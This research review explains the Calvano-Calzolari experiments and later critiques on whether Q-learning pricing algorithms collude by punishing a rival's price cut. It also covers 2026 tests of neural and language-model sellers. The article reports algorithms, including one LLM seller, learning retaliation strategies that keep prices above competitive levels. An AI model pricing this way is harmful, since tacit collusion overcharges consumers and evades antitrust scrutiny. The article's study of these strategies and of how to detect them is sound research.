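# Evidence from Giacomo Calzolari and coauthors that pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts

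## What counts as collusion, and how the simulated market works

Pricing algorithms are programs that set a firm's prices. In the older kind, a programmer writes the pricing rule. A newer kind learns its own rule by trial and error. The firm sets a goal, normally profit, and the program tries different prices and increasingly repeats the ones that have worked well. Since about 2015, economists, lawyers and competition authorities have asked whether two such programs, used by rival firms, could settle on high prices without being told to and without exchanging messages. Such an outcome is called algorithmic collusion.

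In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let pairs of simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. They found that the algorithms consistently came to charge more than competing firms would. Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but the four economists argued that their algorithms were colluding in the economist's sense, chiefly because when they forced one algorithm to cut its price, a period of low prices followed that made the cut unprofitable.

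### Why high prices are not enough

Economists use the word "collusion" more narrowly than most people do. Calvano and colleagues take their definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, for whom collusion requires a "reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason "to consistently price above the competitive level". Under such a scheme, each firm keeps its price high because its rivals' future prices depend on what it charges today. The textbook example is the grim trigger, a strategy that keeps the price high until any firm departs from it and then charges the low price for ever. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, contrasts this with firms that persuade a government to forbid prices below a certain level. Their prices may well be supracompetitive, meaning higher than they would charge if they competed in a single period,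 but the firms are not colluding, because the price floor comes from regulation.

Under this definition, collusion requires memory, because a program with no record of past prices cannot punish a price cut. It also requires programs to give some weight to future profit, because otherwise the prospect of punishment would not deter them from cutting prices.

Waltman and Kaymak's earlier study, *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), shows why this matters. They simulated firms that choose how much to produce and can raise the market price by producing less. They called any joint profit above the one-period equilibrium level collusive, and they found such profits even among firms with no memory. Calvano and colleagues object that output fell even further when the algorithms had no memory or no concern for the future, which suggests a failure to learn. The detailed results, which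 Waltman reprinted in *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, are less clear-cut. The table gives the firms' average joint output at a common learning rate. Full collusion would mean an output of 18 in every row.

| Firms | One-period equilibrium | No memory | Memory, short-sighted | Memory, far-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
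| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

Firms without memory restricted output more than far-sighted firms in markets with four or five firms, but less in markets with two or six. Short-sighted firms with memory restricted output less than far-sighted firms at every market size. A weaker form of the objection still holds, and it is sufficient. Algorithms that were unable to punish still restricted output about as much as those that could, so the restriction alone is not evidence of punishment.

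Waltman and Kaymak explained their result without any threat. In their model, two memoryless firms choose between the competitive output and a lower one. A firm experiments less often when the gap between its two estimated payoffs is wide, and the gap is much wider when both firms produce the lower output. One firm's experiment is enough to end that profitable state, and both firms must experiment at once to restore it. The simultaneous experiments are still more likely, so both firms produce the lower output most of the time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) also explains without punishment why memoryless algorithms can keep up such behaviour for a while, but its explanation is based on random-walk dynamics.

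### Why the difference matters for competition policy

Calvano and colleagues argue that the cause of high prices matters in practice. They say high prices that come from bad optimisation should not trouble an antitrust authority for long, because firms would very likely soon drop software that optimises badly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Calvano and Calzolari report that sceptics make a similar argument. If the algorithms have merely failed to learn to compete, the sceptics say, the problem should fade as the technology improves.

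This is plausible but not certain. Harrington imagines a manager who adopts a learning algorithm, sees profits rise above their old level and keeps using it. The manager can't easily see that a price cut might have brought in even more. Software that optimises poorly could therefore stay in use for quite a while if both firms profit from it.

Even if the prices do rest on a reward-punishment scheme, they may not be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, forbids firms to agree not to compete, and courts look for evidence that they communicated. Harrington points out that collusion without such an agreement is lawful, largely because courts cannot observe managers' thinking and so cannot tell a collusive pricing strategy from a competitive one. Calvano and colleagues add that this leniency also rests on a belief that people rarely manage to collude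 without communicating. They write that their results "should probably ring an alarm bell", since a tolerant policy might now allow too many cases of collusion.

They also suggest that an authority that suspects collusion could subpoena the pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the industry, which it cannot do with managers. That would lower the risk of condemning innocent firms. In a policy article in *Science*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), joined by Harrington, proposed that antitrust policy shift its attention from communications to pricing rules, and that investigators simulate price cuts to look for retaliation. They conceded that such a test would be hard to put into practice, that many algorithms are opaque, and that courts may be unwilling or unable to handle the technical evidence. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, notes that most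 scholars still see a gap in liability for algorithms that collude without an agreement, but argues that existing antitrust law can cover them.

### The market

The baseline market has two firms with similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both firms set a price at the same moment, and the logit demand formula, a standard model of how buyers divide themselves among competing products, determines how much each firm sells. For firm 1 the quantity is

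q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a = 2 is the quality of each product, and μ = 1/4 reflects how different the products are in buyers' eyes. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the Nash price, neither firm could earn more in a one-period game by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximizes the firms' joint profit. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a later critique of the experiment, puts the Nash price at 1.473, with a profit of 0.223 per firm, and the monopoly price at 1.925, with a profit of 0.3375 per firm. Perfect collusion would therefore raise profits by about half.

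The formula also shows how much a firm gains by undercutting. If both firms charge 1.925 and one drops to 1.66, its profit for that period rises from 0.3375 to about 0.41, while its rival's falls to about 0.20. Under a grim trigger, the firm that undercuts earns 0.41 once and 0.223 in every later period, instead of 0.3375 throughout. Whether this deters it depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Holding the price is more profitable if δ is above roughly 0.39, which agrees with the threshold of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues report. They set δ at 0.95, so in theory the firms could easily sustain collusion, but it was uncertain whether trial and error would lead to it.

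### The learning algorithm

Both firms set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each situation. The actions are 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period the algorithm revises a single entry, the one for the situation s it was in and the price p it charged:

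new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ π + δ × (highest Q in the next situation) ]

Here π is the profit just earned, and the learning rate α controls how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. In the authors' "representative experiment", the setting they analyse most closely, α is 0.15. The table's initial values are the payoffs each price would bring against a rival who picks prices at random.

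The formula contains no term for agreement or punishment, but an algorithm can learn to respond to low prices with low prices because the situation includes the rival's last price. The term with δ brings later profits into today's estimate, so the entry for a price cut can come to reflect the rival's reaction.

An algorithm that always chose the price with the highest entry would learn little about the other prices. So in period t, each algorithm picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), which shrinks over time. With the representative value of β, 0.000004, about two choices in three are random after 100,000 periods, one in seven after 500,000 and one in fifty after a million.

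Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment. When two algorithms learn at once, each changes the other's environment, and no general theorem guarantees that they will settle on stable strategies. Calvano and colleagues therefore treated a session, one complete run of two algorithms against each other, as settled when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. They limited sessions to a billion periods, and nearly all settled before then.

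The algorithms took about 400,000 periods to settle when exploration was limited and several million when it was extensive. At the midpoint of the settings the authors tried, the average was 850,000 periods, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. The authors treat the time scale as an open problem, though they note that profits begin to rise long before behaviour settles and that firms could train their software in advance. To see how much advance training would help, they took algorithms that had already settled, paired them with new rivals and switched off random exploration. Profits first fell almost to the competitive level, because each algorithm had adapted to one rival, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

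### What the algorithms earned

The authors measure the outcome by the profit gain, which places average profit on a scale from the Nash level (0) to the monopoly level (1):

profit gain = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223)

Over the 1,000 sessions of the representative experiment, the mean profit gain was 84.9 percent. That corresponds to a profit of about 0.320 per firm per period, roughly 44 percent more than at the Nash price. The average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent across a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, so the result does not depend on one choice of settings. Low profit gains are harder to interpret because the Nash price falls between two of the 15 available prices. If both firms charged the next price up, the profit gain would already be about 12 percent.

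In a little over a quarter of the sessions, the two algorithms ended up charging the same constant price. In 37 percent, each settled on a constant price but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly over two periods. Prices rarely reached the monopoly price.

All of this describes outcomes, and under Harrington's definition outcomes cannot settle whether the algorithms colluded. That depends on each algorithm's learned strategy, the fixed rule it ends up using to set this period's price from last period's prices. A learned strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn more against the rival's, and two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. When two algorithms settle on constant prices, they face the same pair of last-period prices every period, and that pair is called on path. The other 224 possible pairs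 are off path and arise only after a disturbance, so any punishment for undercutting must be in the learned responses to those pairs.

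## The forced price cut, the punishment and the return to high prices

To see the off-path responses, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price after both had settled, and recorded what followed.

### The test, period by period

In period 0 both algorithms charge their settled prices. In period 1 the experimenters force one of them, the deviator, to charge its static best response, the price that earns it the most in that single period if the rival's price does not change. The rival still charges its settled price in period 1, because its learned strategy depends only on the previous period's prices, which were the usual ones. In period 2 the rival responds to the cut for the first time. The experimenters also release the deviator in period 2, and from then on both algorithms follow their learned strategies.

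When a session ended in a price cycle, the experimenters forced a cut from each point of the cycle and averaged the results. Each session's average counts as one observation, so a session with a long cycle carries no more weight than any other.

Averaged over the 1,000 sessions of the representative experiment, both prices were low in period 2 and then climbed gradually back to their old level, in most cases within 5 to 7 periods. Calzolari and his coauthors report that in more than 95 percent of cases, the deviator's discounted profit was lower than if it had never cut its price. Their online appendix gives a figure of 93.6 percent for the experiment as a whole. Sessions varied a good deal in the first periods after the cut, but averaging did not create the pattern of fall and recovery.

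Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the result in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, though they dispute what it means. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the same market. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 98 percent, after 4.7 periods on average.

### A worked example

The most common settled price was 1.78. The demand formula gives the deviator's profit in each of the first three periods, with prices rounded to two decimals:

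| Period | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's sales | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (settled) | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.414 | 0.323 |
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.611 | 0.355 |
| 2 (punishment) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.463 | 0.250 |

The middle row comes from putting p₁ = 1.58 and p₂ = 1.78 into the formula. The deviator's term is e^1.68, or 5.37, and the rival's is e^0.88, or 2.41. The deviator sells 5.37 / (5.37 + 2.41 + 1) = 0.611 units and earns 0.58 on each. The most profitable price for a one-period cut would be about 1.60, which is not among the 15 available prices. The nearest two, 1.58 and 1.62, give almost identical profits.

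The cut raises the deviator's profit by 0.032. The rival then punishes the cut, and the deviator's profit in period 2 is 0.073 below its settled level, or 0.069 after discounting by 0.95. That loss alone is more than twice the gain from the cut, and profit stays below its settled level for several more periods.

In total, the cut lowered the deviator's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. The percentage is small because it is measured against profit over the whole future. At a discount factor of 0.95, a constant stream of profit is worth 20 periods' profit, so a 3 percent loss equals 0.6 of one period's profit, or about 0.19. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar net loss of 0.173, with a gain of 0.035 in the period of the cut and losses of 0.208 afterward.

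These figures are for a single price cut, after which the deviating algorithm returns to its learned strategy. The check for Nash equilibrium tests whether another strategy would have been more profitable.

### Cuts of other sizes

Calvano and colleagues repeated the test for every lower price on the grid. The table shows some of the results for a settled price of 1.78. The two middle columns compare each firm's price in period 2 with its own price in period 1.

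| Forced price | Rival's change | Deviator's change | Cuts that did not pay | Average length of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | −13% | +9% | 99% | 5.9 periods |
| 1.51 | −13% | +3% | 98% | 5.7 periods |
| 1.58 | −13% | −2% | 96% | 5.7 periods |
| 1.66 | −13% | −5% | 98% | 5.6 periods |
| 1.74 | −13% | −11% | 98% | 5.6 periods |

The rival's response hardly depends on the size of the forced cut. The rival lowers its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.55, whether the deviator has undercut it by 0.04 or by 0.35. In period 2 the deviator raises its price after a deep cut and lowers it further after a shallow one, so that in every row it charges between 1.55 and 1.58.

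Cuts from other settled prices gave similar results. The lowest share of unprofitable cuts in the full table is 82 percent, for a cut from 1.62 to 1.54, but only about 1 percent of cases started from 1.62. The experimenters also held the deviator at the Nash price for five periods in a row, and prices recovered in much the same way as after a single period.

### What kind of punishment it is

After a shallow cut, the deviator lowers its own price further. This is odd because when it regains control in period 2, the last price it has seen from its rival is still the high one. If it expected the rival to stay there, it would have no reason to go below its one-period best response. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the deviator must at least be anticipating the punishment, and they are tempted to say that it takes part. Its behavior can be described more plainly as following a learned strategy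 that sets a low price whenever either firm's last price departed from its usual level. This rule could have developed because low prices from the rival usually followed such departures.

Prices recover after the punishment, so the pattern does not resemble a grim trigger, in which punishment is permanent. An algorithm that remembers one period can play a version of that strategy by charging the high price only if both firms charged it last period. Calzolari and his coauthors never observed this, and they attribute its absence to random exploration. Eventually one algorithm would try another price by chance, and both would then be stuck at the low price until they happened to try the high one at the same time.

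After about a million periods, one choice in fifty is random. At that rate, a pair playing grim trigger would leave the high price about once every 27 periods. To get back, both algorithms would have to choose at random in the same period and both draw the high price out of 15, which would happen about once in 560,000 periods. A pair that kept to this strategy would therefore spend nearly all its time at the low price and earn little from it. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues set the initial table to the payoffs a firm would earn against a grim-trigger rival, but the algorithms still learned a punishment that lasted only about five periods.

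Calzolari and his coauthors see a closer resemblance to the economist Dilip Abreu's "stick-and-carrot" strategies. Under those strategies, when one firm departs from the high price, all the firms, including the deviator, must fight a short, severe price war and then go straight back to the high price. The algorithms' punishment is also short, and the deviator's price also falls. But the punishment ends gradually, and it is milder than it could be, since prices stay above the Nash price. At 1.54, the price is still 0.07 above the Nash price, although it has fallen more than three-quarters of the way there from 1.78.

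### Two further arguments for punishment

When Calvano and colleagues forced a small cut in the deviator's price, from 1.78 to 1.74, both prices then dropped to about 1.55 before recovering. They call this overshooting. They argue that it would be hard to explain as a mechanical return to the settled prices but "makes perfect sense as part of a punishment".

The argument rules out the simplest kind of mechanical return, in which each period closes part of the gap, but not every kind. Two fixed pricing rules can send prices down before sending them back up, even if the fall does nothing to keep prices high. The overshooting matters as evidence because the accompanying loss of profit makes the price cut a bad move.

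Calzolari and his coauthors also compare different settings of the learning rate and the exploration rate. The profit gain tended to be higher in settings where the rival cut its price by a larger percentage after the deviation, with a correlation of 76.2 percent. They take this as another sign of genuine collusion.

The link between larger price drops and larger profit gains is weaker evidence for the role of punishment than it looks. In the tables of Calzolari and coauthors, the rival's price falls to between about 1.50 and 1.60 almost regardless of where it started. That is a drop of 8 or 9 percent from a settled price of 1.66, and of 16 to 20 percent from 1.93. Higher settled prices bring higher profits over most of this range, so the size of the drop and the profit gain would rise together even if harsher punishment had no role in keeping prices up.

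### The graph of strategies

The forced cut tests only some of the situations a learned strategy covers. To show them all, Calzolari and coauthors drew each pair of strategies as a graph with 225 points, one for every possible pair of last-period prices. An arrow leads from each point to the pair of prices the two strategies produce next. Following the arrows from any point shows how play would continue. The settled prices form a point whose arrow leads back to itself, or a small loop if the session ended in a cycle.

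They chose this method because averaging the strategies themselves revealed little. Strategies differed greatly from session to session, even among algorithms that had settled on the same prices, because each pair's way of coordinating depended on chance events in its history.

In 92 percent of sessions, all 225 points in the graph eventually lead to the settled prices, and in 98 percent, all but at most a few do. The median path takes 5 periods, and few take more than 10. Many of the paths pass through the same handful of points. In the session that the paper examines in detail, the two firms' prices first move towards similar low levels from almost any starting point, and then rise together to the settled level.

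High prices therefore return even if both firms depart from them at once. Calzolari and his coauthors consider this robustness necessary for algorithms that keep experimenting while they learn, since an accidental price change would soon have ended any arrangement that could not recover from it. The same graph shows that the algorithms respond to price rises in much the same way as to cuts, and critics have based an objection on this similarity.

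### Where the pattern weakens and where it lasts longer

The appendix by Calvano and colleagues repeats the forced cut in many altered markets. These are some of the results:

| Market | Profit gain | Rival's first price drop | Cuts that did not pay | Average length of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, two firms | 85% | 12.7% | 94% | 5.7 periods |
| Three firms | 64% | 7.8% | 88% | 11.7 periods |
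| Four firms | 56% | 8.0% | 90% | 18.4 periods |
| 100 available prices | 70% | 7.1% | 99% | 23.3 periods |
| Two-period memory | 57% | 3.0% | 44% | 24.0 periods |
| Random entry and exit | 58% | 0.6% | 43% | 9.6 periods |

The authors describe the punishment as longer and generally harsher with three firms than with two. It does last twice as long, but the first price drop is smaller and slightly more of the cuts are profitable. When the authors gave three firms more time to explore, the first drop rose to 14.6 percent, the punishment shortened to 7.5 periods and 91 percent of cuts were unprofitable.

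The pattern nearly disappears when a third firm enters and leaves the market at random. The rivals barely react to a price cut, and more than half of the cuts are profitable. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the added uncertainty and the larger table, which leaves each entry with fewer visits. Algorithms with a two-period memory also have a much larger table, and more than half of the cuts against them are profitable.

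In both of these simulated markets, the profit gain was still close to 60 percent, so profits stayed well above the Nash level even though punishment was usually too weak to deter a price cut. Punishment therefore cannot account for all the high prices that Q-learning produces, although this does not undermine the baseline result, where the punishment was strong enough to deter a cut.

### The same test on other learners

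Three studies from 2026 applied versions of the forced cut to algorithms that learn or update differently. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested whether soft actor-critic algorithms could learn to collude faster than Q-learning, which he says takes about a million periods. These algorithms use neural networks instead of a table. They can charge any price in a range, and one experience also changes their estimates for neighbouring prices.

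After 50,000 periods, 36 percent of forced cuts were unprofitable. In those cases the rival punished the cut for one period, and the two algorithms then raised their prices step by step, each matching the other. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83 percent were still unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five periods. With three firms, 30 percent of forced cuts were unprofitable.

This is faster but much less reliable than the 2020 result, and the average profit gain was only about 30 percent. The 36 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because 41 percent of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level and there was little extra profit to protect. Frick notes that the profitable cuts typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. This is partly because the measure averages over 100 periods, so even a 20 percent gain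 in one period would appear as 0.2 percent.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, kept Q-learning but had the two firms' algorithms update prices at random times instead of always at the same moment. They varied how often the updates coincided. They also forced cuts to random lower prices and tested whether a clustering method could distinguish the reactions of trained algorithms from those of untrained ones.

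The punishment pattern and the high profits persisted when each algorithm could see its rival's current price. When each saw only the average price its rival had charged since its own last update, the pattern faded as updates became independent, and profits fell to little more than random pricing would earn. The study ran each setting ten times and compared the shapes of price paths, without calculating whether the price cuts were profitable. Still, it suggests that punishment in the 2020 experiment depended more on timely information about the rival's price than on simultaneous moves.

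Sellers run by large language models differ from other pricing algorithms because they are already trained on text when they enter the market and can explain their choices in words. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) presented evidence from these sellers' prices in ordinary play and their written reasoning that they use reward-punishment strategies. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested a forced price cut instead. They copied a running market, made one seller cut its price in the copy, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions.

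Even a seller that maximizes only its current profit will follow a rival's price cut part of the way, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of its size. Tran and Yu therefore looked for a stronger response. Q-learning algorithms in the 2020 market lowered their price by 1.3 times the deviator's cut, and the cut lost money. Of nine language-model sellers that worked from a prompt alone, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded strongly enough to suggest punishment, matching a 10 percent cut in full. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its profits were too noisy to show whether the cut had been profitable. Several other models wrote about price wars but did not start any. A seller that maximized only its current profit also reproduced the price correlation that the 2024 study had counted as evidence of punishment.

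Tran and Yu also trained small language models by trial and error. Models that practised against copies of themselves learned fixed prices and ignored their rivals. Others practised against a scripted seller that copied their last price. They learned to keep prices high but did not respond when a rival undercut them, so undercutting them was profitable. Another group practised against a seller that regularly undercut them and learned to match its cuts. When the researchers paired these models with their own copies, a 10 percent cut lost money in four of nine training runs. The pairs that ignored cuts and the pairs that matched them charged almost the same prices and earned almost the same profits, so the researchers could distinguish them only by forcing a cut.

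## Checks that the high prices were not a failure to learn

An algorithm that has failed to discover profitable price cuts will keep its price high whether or not its rival can punish it. Calvano and colleagues therefore reran their experiment in two settings where an algorithm that had learned well should compete on price. In one, the algorithms had no memory, and in the other, they gave little or no weight to future profit.

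### Markets in which punishment cannot work

Without memory, the algorithms' profit gain was only slightly above the roughly 12 percent that the price grid alone can produce. This control was an easy learning problem, since a table without memory has 15 entries instead of 3,375. The experimenters also set the discount factor to 0, reasoning that future profit cannot affect a firm's choice if its price today changes nothing tomorrow. That is true of a firm that knows its market, but the discount factor still affects how an algorithm learns. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* proves that, in markets where the cheaper firm makes all the sales, memoryless Q-learning eventually reaches the Nash outcome if exploration continues. In its simulations, however, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. The 2020 control therefore does not show how soon memoryless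 algorithms with a discount factor of 0.95 would have learned to compete.

The short-sighted control kept the memory and the full table, and changed only the discount factor. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent as the discount factor dropped to 0.35. The decline began well before the discount factor reached the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.4.

As the discount factor δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount factor also affects how fast the algorithms learn. Once an algorithm's estimate settles, it is roughly the profit per period divided by (1 − δ), so the current period's profit makes up a share α(1 − δ) of the new estimate. With α at 0.15, that share is 0.75 percent when δ is 0.95, but 15 percent when δ is 0. A short-sighted algorithm therefore forgets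 old experience quickly, and its latest experience may reflect a random price from its rival. If this explanation is right, it strengthens the control, because faster forgetting raised profits at low discount factors and so cannot explain why profits fell.

### Whether the learned strategies were best responses

The two controls concern altered markets. To look for missed opportunities in the original one, the experimenters took each pair of settled algorithms and held one algorithm's learned strategy fixed. The other then faces a stable environment, in which the true long-run payoff of every price can be calculated:

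true Q(s, p) = π(p, r(s)) + δ × (highest true Q in the next situation)

Here r(s) is the price that the rival's strategy sets in situation s, and the next situation is the pair of prices p and r(s). Solving these equations for all 3,375 entries gives the best response, which the experimenters compared with what the algorithm had learned. Unlike the test with a forced price cut, this comparison allows for any sequence of later prices.

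In 50.5 percent of sessions, both algorithms were playing a best response on path, so their strategies formed a Nash equilibrium. The share depended heavily on how the session had settled:

| Settled prices | Share of sessions | Nash equilibria | Profit gain | Payoff forgone on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and equal | 27.7% | 68.6% | 0.866 | 0.1% |
| Constant but different | 36.6% | 66.1% | 0.855 | 0.1% |
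| Two-period cycle | 23.8% | 29.4% | 0.846 | 0.2% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 2.5% | 0.793 | 0.4% |
| All sessions | 100% | 50.5% | 0.849 | 0.2% |

The other half of the sessions came close to equilibrium. The mean loss was 0.2 percent of all discounted future profit, or roughly 4 percent of one period's profit. Calvano and colleagues say that in many cases the algorithm had merely settled on the grid price on the wrong side of the ideal one. They also point out that a two-period cycle gives the algorithms twice as many on-path situations to get right. That cannot fully explain the low share of equilibria among cycles. If the algorithms got each situation right independently 67 percent of the time, the rate in sessions with constant prices, about 45 percent of two-period cycles would be equilibria, but only 29 percent were.

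Sessions that reached equilibrium had an average profit gain of 0.854, against 0.849 for all sessions. If missed price cuts had been holding prices up, the equilibrium sessions, which had none, should have been less profitable. Across the grid of learning and exploration settings, the average loss from not making the best deviation never exceeded 1.2 percent, and profit gain and equilibrium play had a weak positive correlation of 0.12. These small losses are hard to reconcile with the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who found an average gain of 17.5 percent from the best possible deviation.

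The algorithms did worse off path, in situations that do not arise once their prices have settled. They very rarely played a best response in all 225 situations, and the mean loss over all situations was 1.8 percent. Economists usually consider a threat of punishment credible only if carrying it out is worthwhile for the firm that does so. The algorithms seldom met that standard in full, which is unsurprising because they learn by experience and reach most situations only by chance.

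### High prices without memory or patience

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, ran similar controls and got the opposite result. Their two firms sell identical products at a unit cost of 2, and buyers take the cheaper one at any price up to 10. Competition should push prices down to 2.03 or 2.13, the two Nash prices on their grid. The algorithms had no memory and were set to maximize only current profit, yet prices in all 100 runs settled well above the Nash level, with a median of 8.34 and a minimum of 5.06.

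Adding memory while leaving the algorithms short-sighted raised the median price only to 8.75. With both memory and a discount factor of 0.95, the median reached the monopoly price of 10. Most of the increase over the Nash price therefore occurred even when punishment could not have played any part.

Asker and colleagues traced the result to which estimates the algorithms update. Standard Q-learning, which they call asynchronous, revises one estimate per period. A synchronous algorithm also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and revises all its estimates at once. Short-sighted synchronous algorithms settled at 2.13 in every run, after about 105 periods.

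Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted synchronous algorithms competed, but when they gave the algorithms memory and a discount factor of 0.95, the median price rose to 6.25. Patience and memory therefore mattered. Calvano and colleagues count this as genuine collusion. Asker and colleagues are more cautious. Even a synchronous algorithm does not observe what would have happened in the periods after a price cut it never made, so its estimate of those later profits can still depend on the random values it started with.

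### How a profitable price cut stays hidden

Asker and colleagues' algorithms never chose a price at random. They always charged the price with the highest estimate, and the initial estimates, between 10 and 20, were all above the largest possible profit of 8, a method called optimistic initialization. When an algorithm first tries a price, it earns less than estimated, so it lowers the estimate for that price and moves on to another. The algorithm therefore keeps exploring until its estimates have fallen to the level of actual profits.

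In one run, both firms ended up charging 8.89. They split the market and earned about 3.45 each, although a firm that dropped to 8.79 would have taken every sale and earned 6.79. Suppose an algorithm first estimated that it would earn 15 at 8.79, but tried that price only when its rival charged even less. Each trial without a sale would cut the estimate by a tenth, leaving it at about 3.43 after 14 trials. That is just below what the firm earns at 8.89, so the algorithm would stop trying 8.79 and never correct its estimate.

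A single random trial could undo this. If the algorithm charged 8.79 once while its rival was at 8.89, its estimate for 8.79 would rise to about 3.77, higher than for any other price. The algorithms are also more likely to get stuck this way at high prices than at low ones. Both firms stay at a shared price only if each earns more from half the market at that price than its estimate for any other price, and half the market is worth more at a high price.

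Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a related problem that persists even with some random exploration. They studied memoryless Q-learning in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, each player gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the cooperator gets 1.8.

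While both algorithms cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and earns 3.8, so its estimate for defection slowly rises until one of them switches to defecting. The other then earns only 1.8 by cooperating, so it soon switches too. Both now earn 2, and their estimates for defection fall quickly because the algorithms update them almost every period. They rarely try cooperation, so its estimate stays near the value it had when both were cooperating. That estimate is soon the higher of the two again, and both return to cooperation. Neither learns how badly cooperation does against a defector, because they switch almost together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

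They proved, in a continuous-time approximation with identical starting estimates, that the cycle disappears once the share of random choices reaches 1 − √((2 − g)/g), where g measures the return to cooperation. The threshold is about 67 percent in the version above, where g is 1.8, but only 18 percent when g is 1.2. Such studies commonly use 10 percent or less. They also proved that algorithms escape the trap if they learn about all actions at the same rate, which explains why synchronous updating restored competition among short-sighted firms.

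### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted that Q-learning can produce high prices by mistake. They called collusion genuine if algorithms keep prices high because they anticipate retaliation, and spurious if they are only missing a chance to earn more. They then compared the two ways of exploring, using one market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2.

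Memoryless algorithms that explored randomly and started with neutral estimates almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one step higher. Those that started with very high estimates and did not explore randomly stayed well above cost. When the algorithms could remember one period, those that explored randomly charged competitive prices at low discount factors and earned over 80 percent of monopoly profit at high ones, whereas those that started with very high estimates charged high prices even when the discount factor was close to 0. After a forced price cut, the algorithms that explored randomly and had high discount factors punished it, but those that started with very high estimates did not if they had no memory or a discount factor close to 0.

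In the 2020 experiment's representative setting, random exploration alone revised each entry about 20 times, which left the starting estimate with about 3 percent of the weight. This is good evidence that Asker and colleagues' result does not carry over to that experiment.

It is less clear that random exploration generally solves the problem. Asker and colleagues added it to their short-sighted algorithms for 10,000 periods, and even with the most exploration they tried, the median price was still 4.15, about twice the cost. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), an earlier version of the reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues emphasized that more exploration had lowered prices and attributed the remaining gap to the high starting estimates. But by the end of the 10,000 periods, the algorithms had tried every price at least 48 times, and at a learning rate of 0.1, a starting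 estimate would then have less than 1 percent of its original weight. The abrupt end of exploration is a more likely cause. About 40 percent of choices were still random when the experimenters switched it off, so each algorithm had learned against a rival that often charged a high price by chance. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, exploration fades gradually, so the algorithms can adjust as their rivals become more predictable.

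Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also point to exploration. They studied algorithms that operate batteries and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and showed that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could be the cause. They found that a regulator might improve outcomes by intervening while the algorithms learn. That remedy suits algorithms that have overlooked a profitable move, but it might not work on a pair that had correctly learned to expect punishment.

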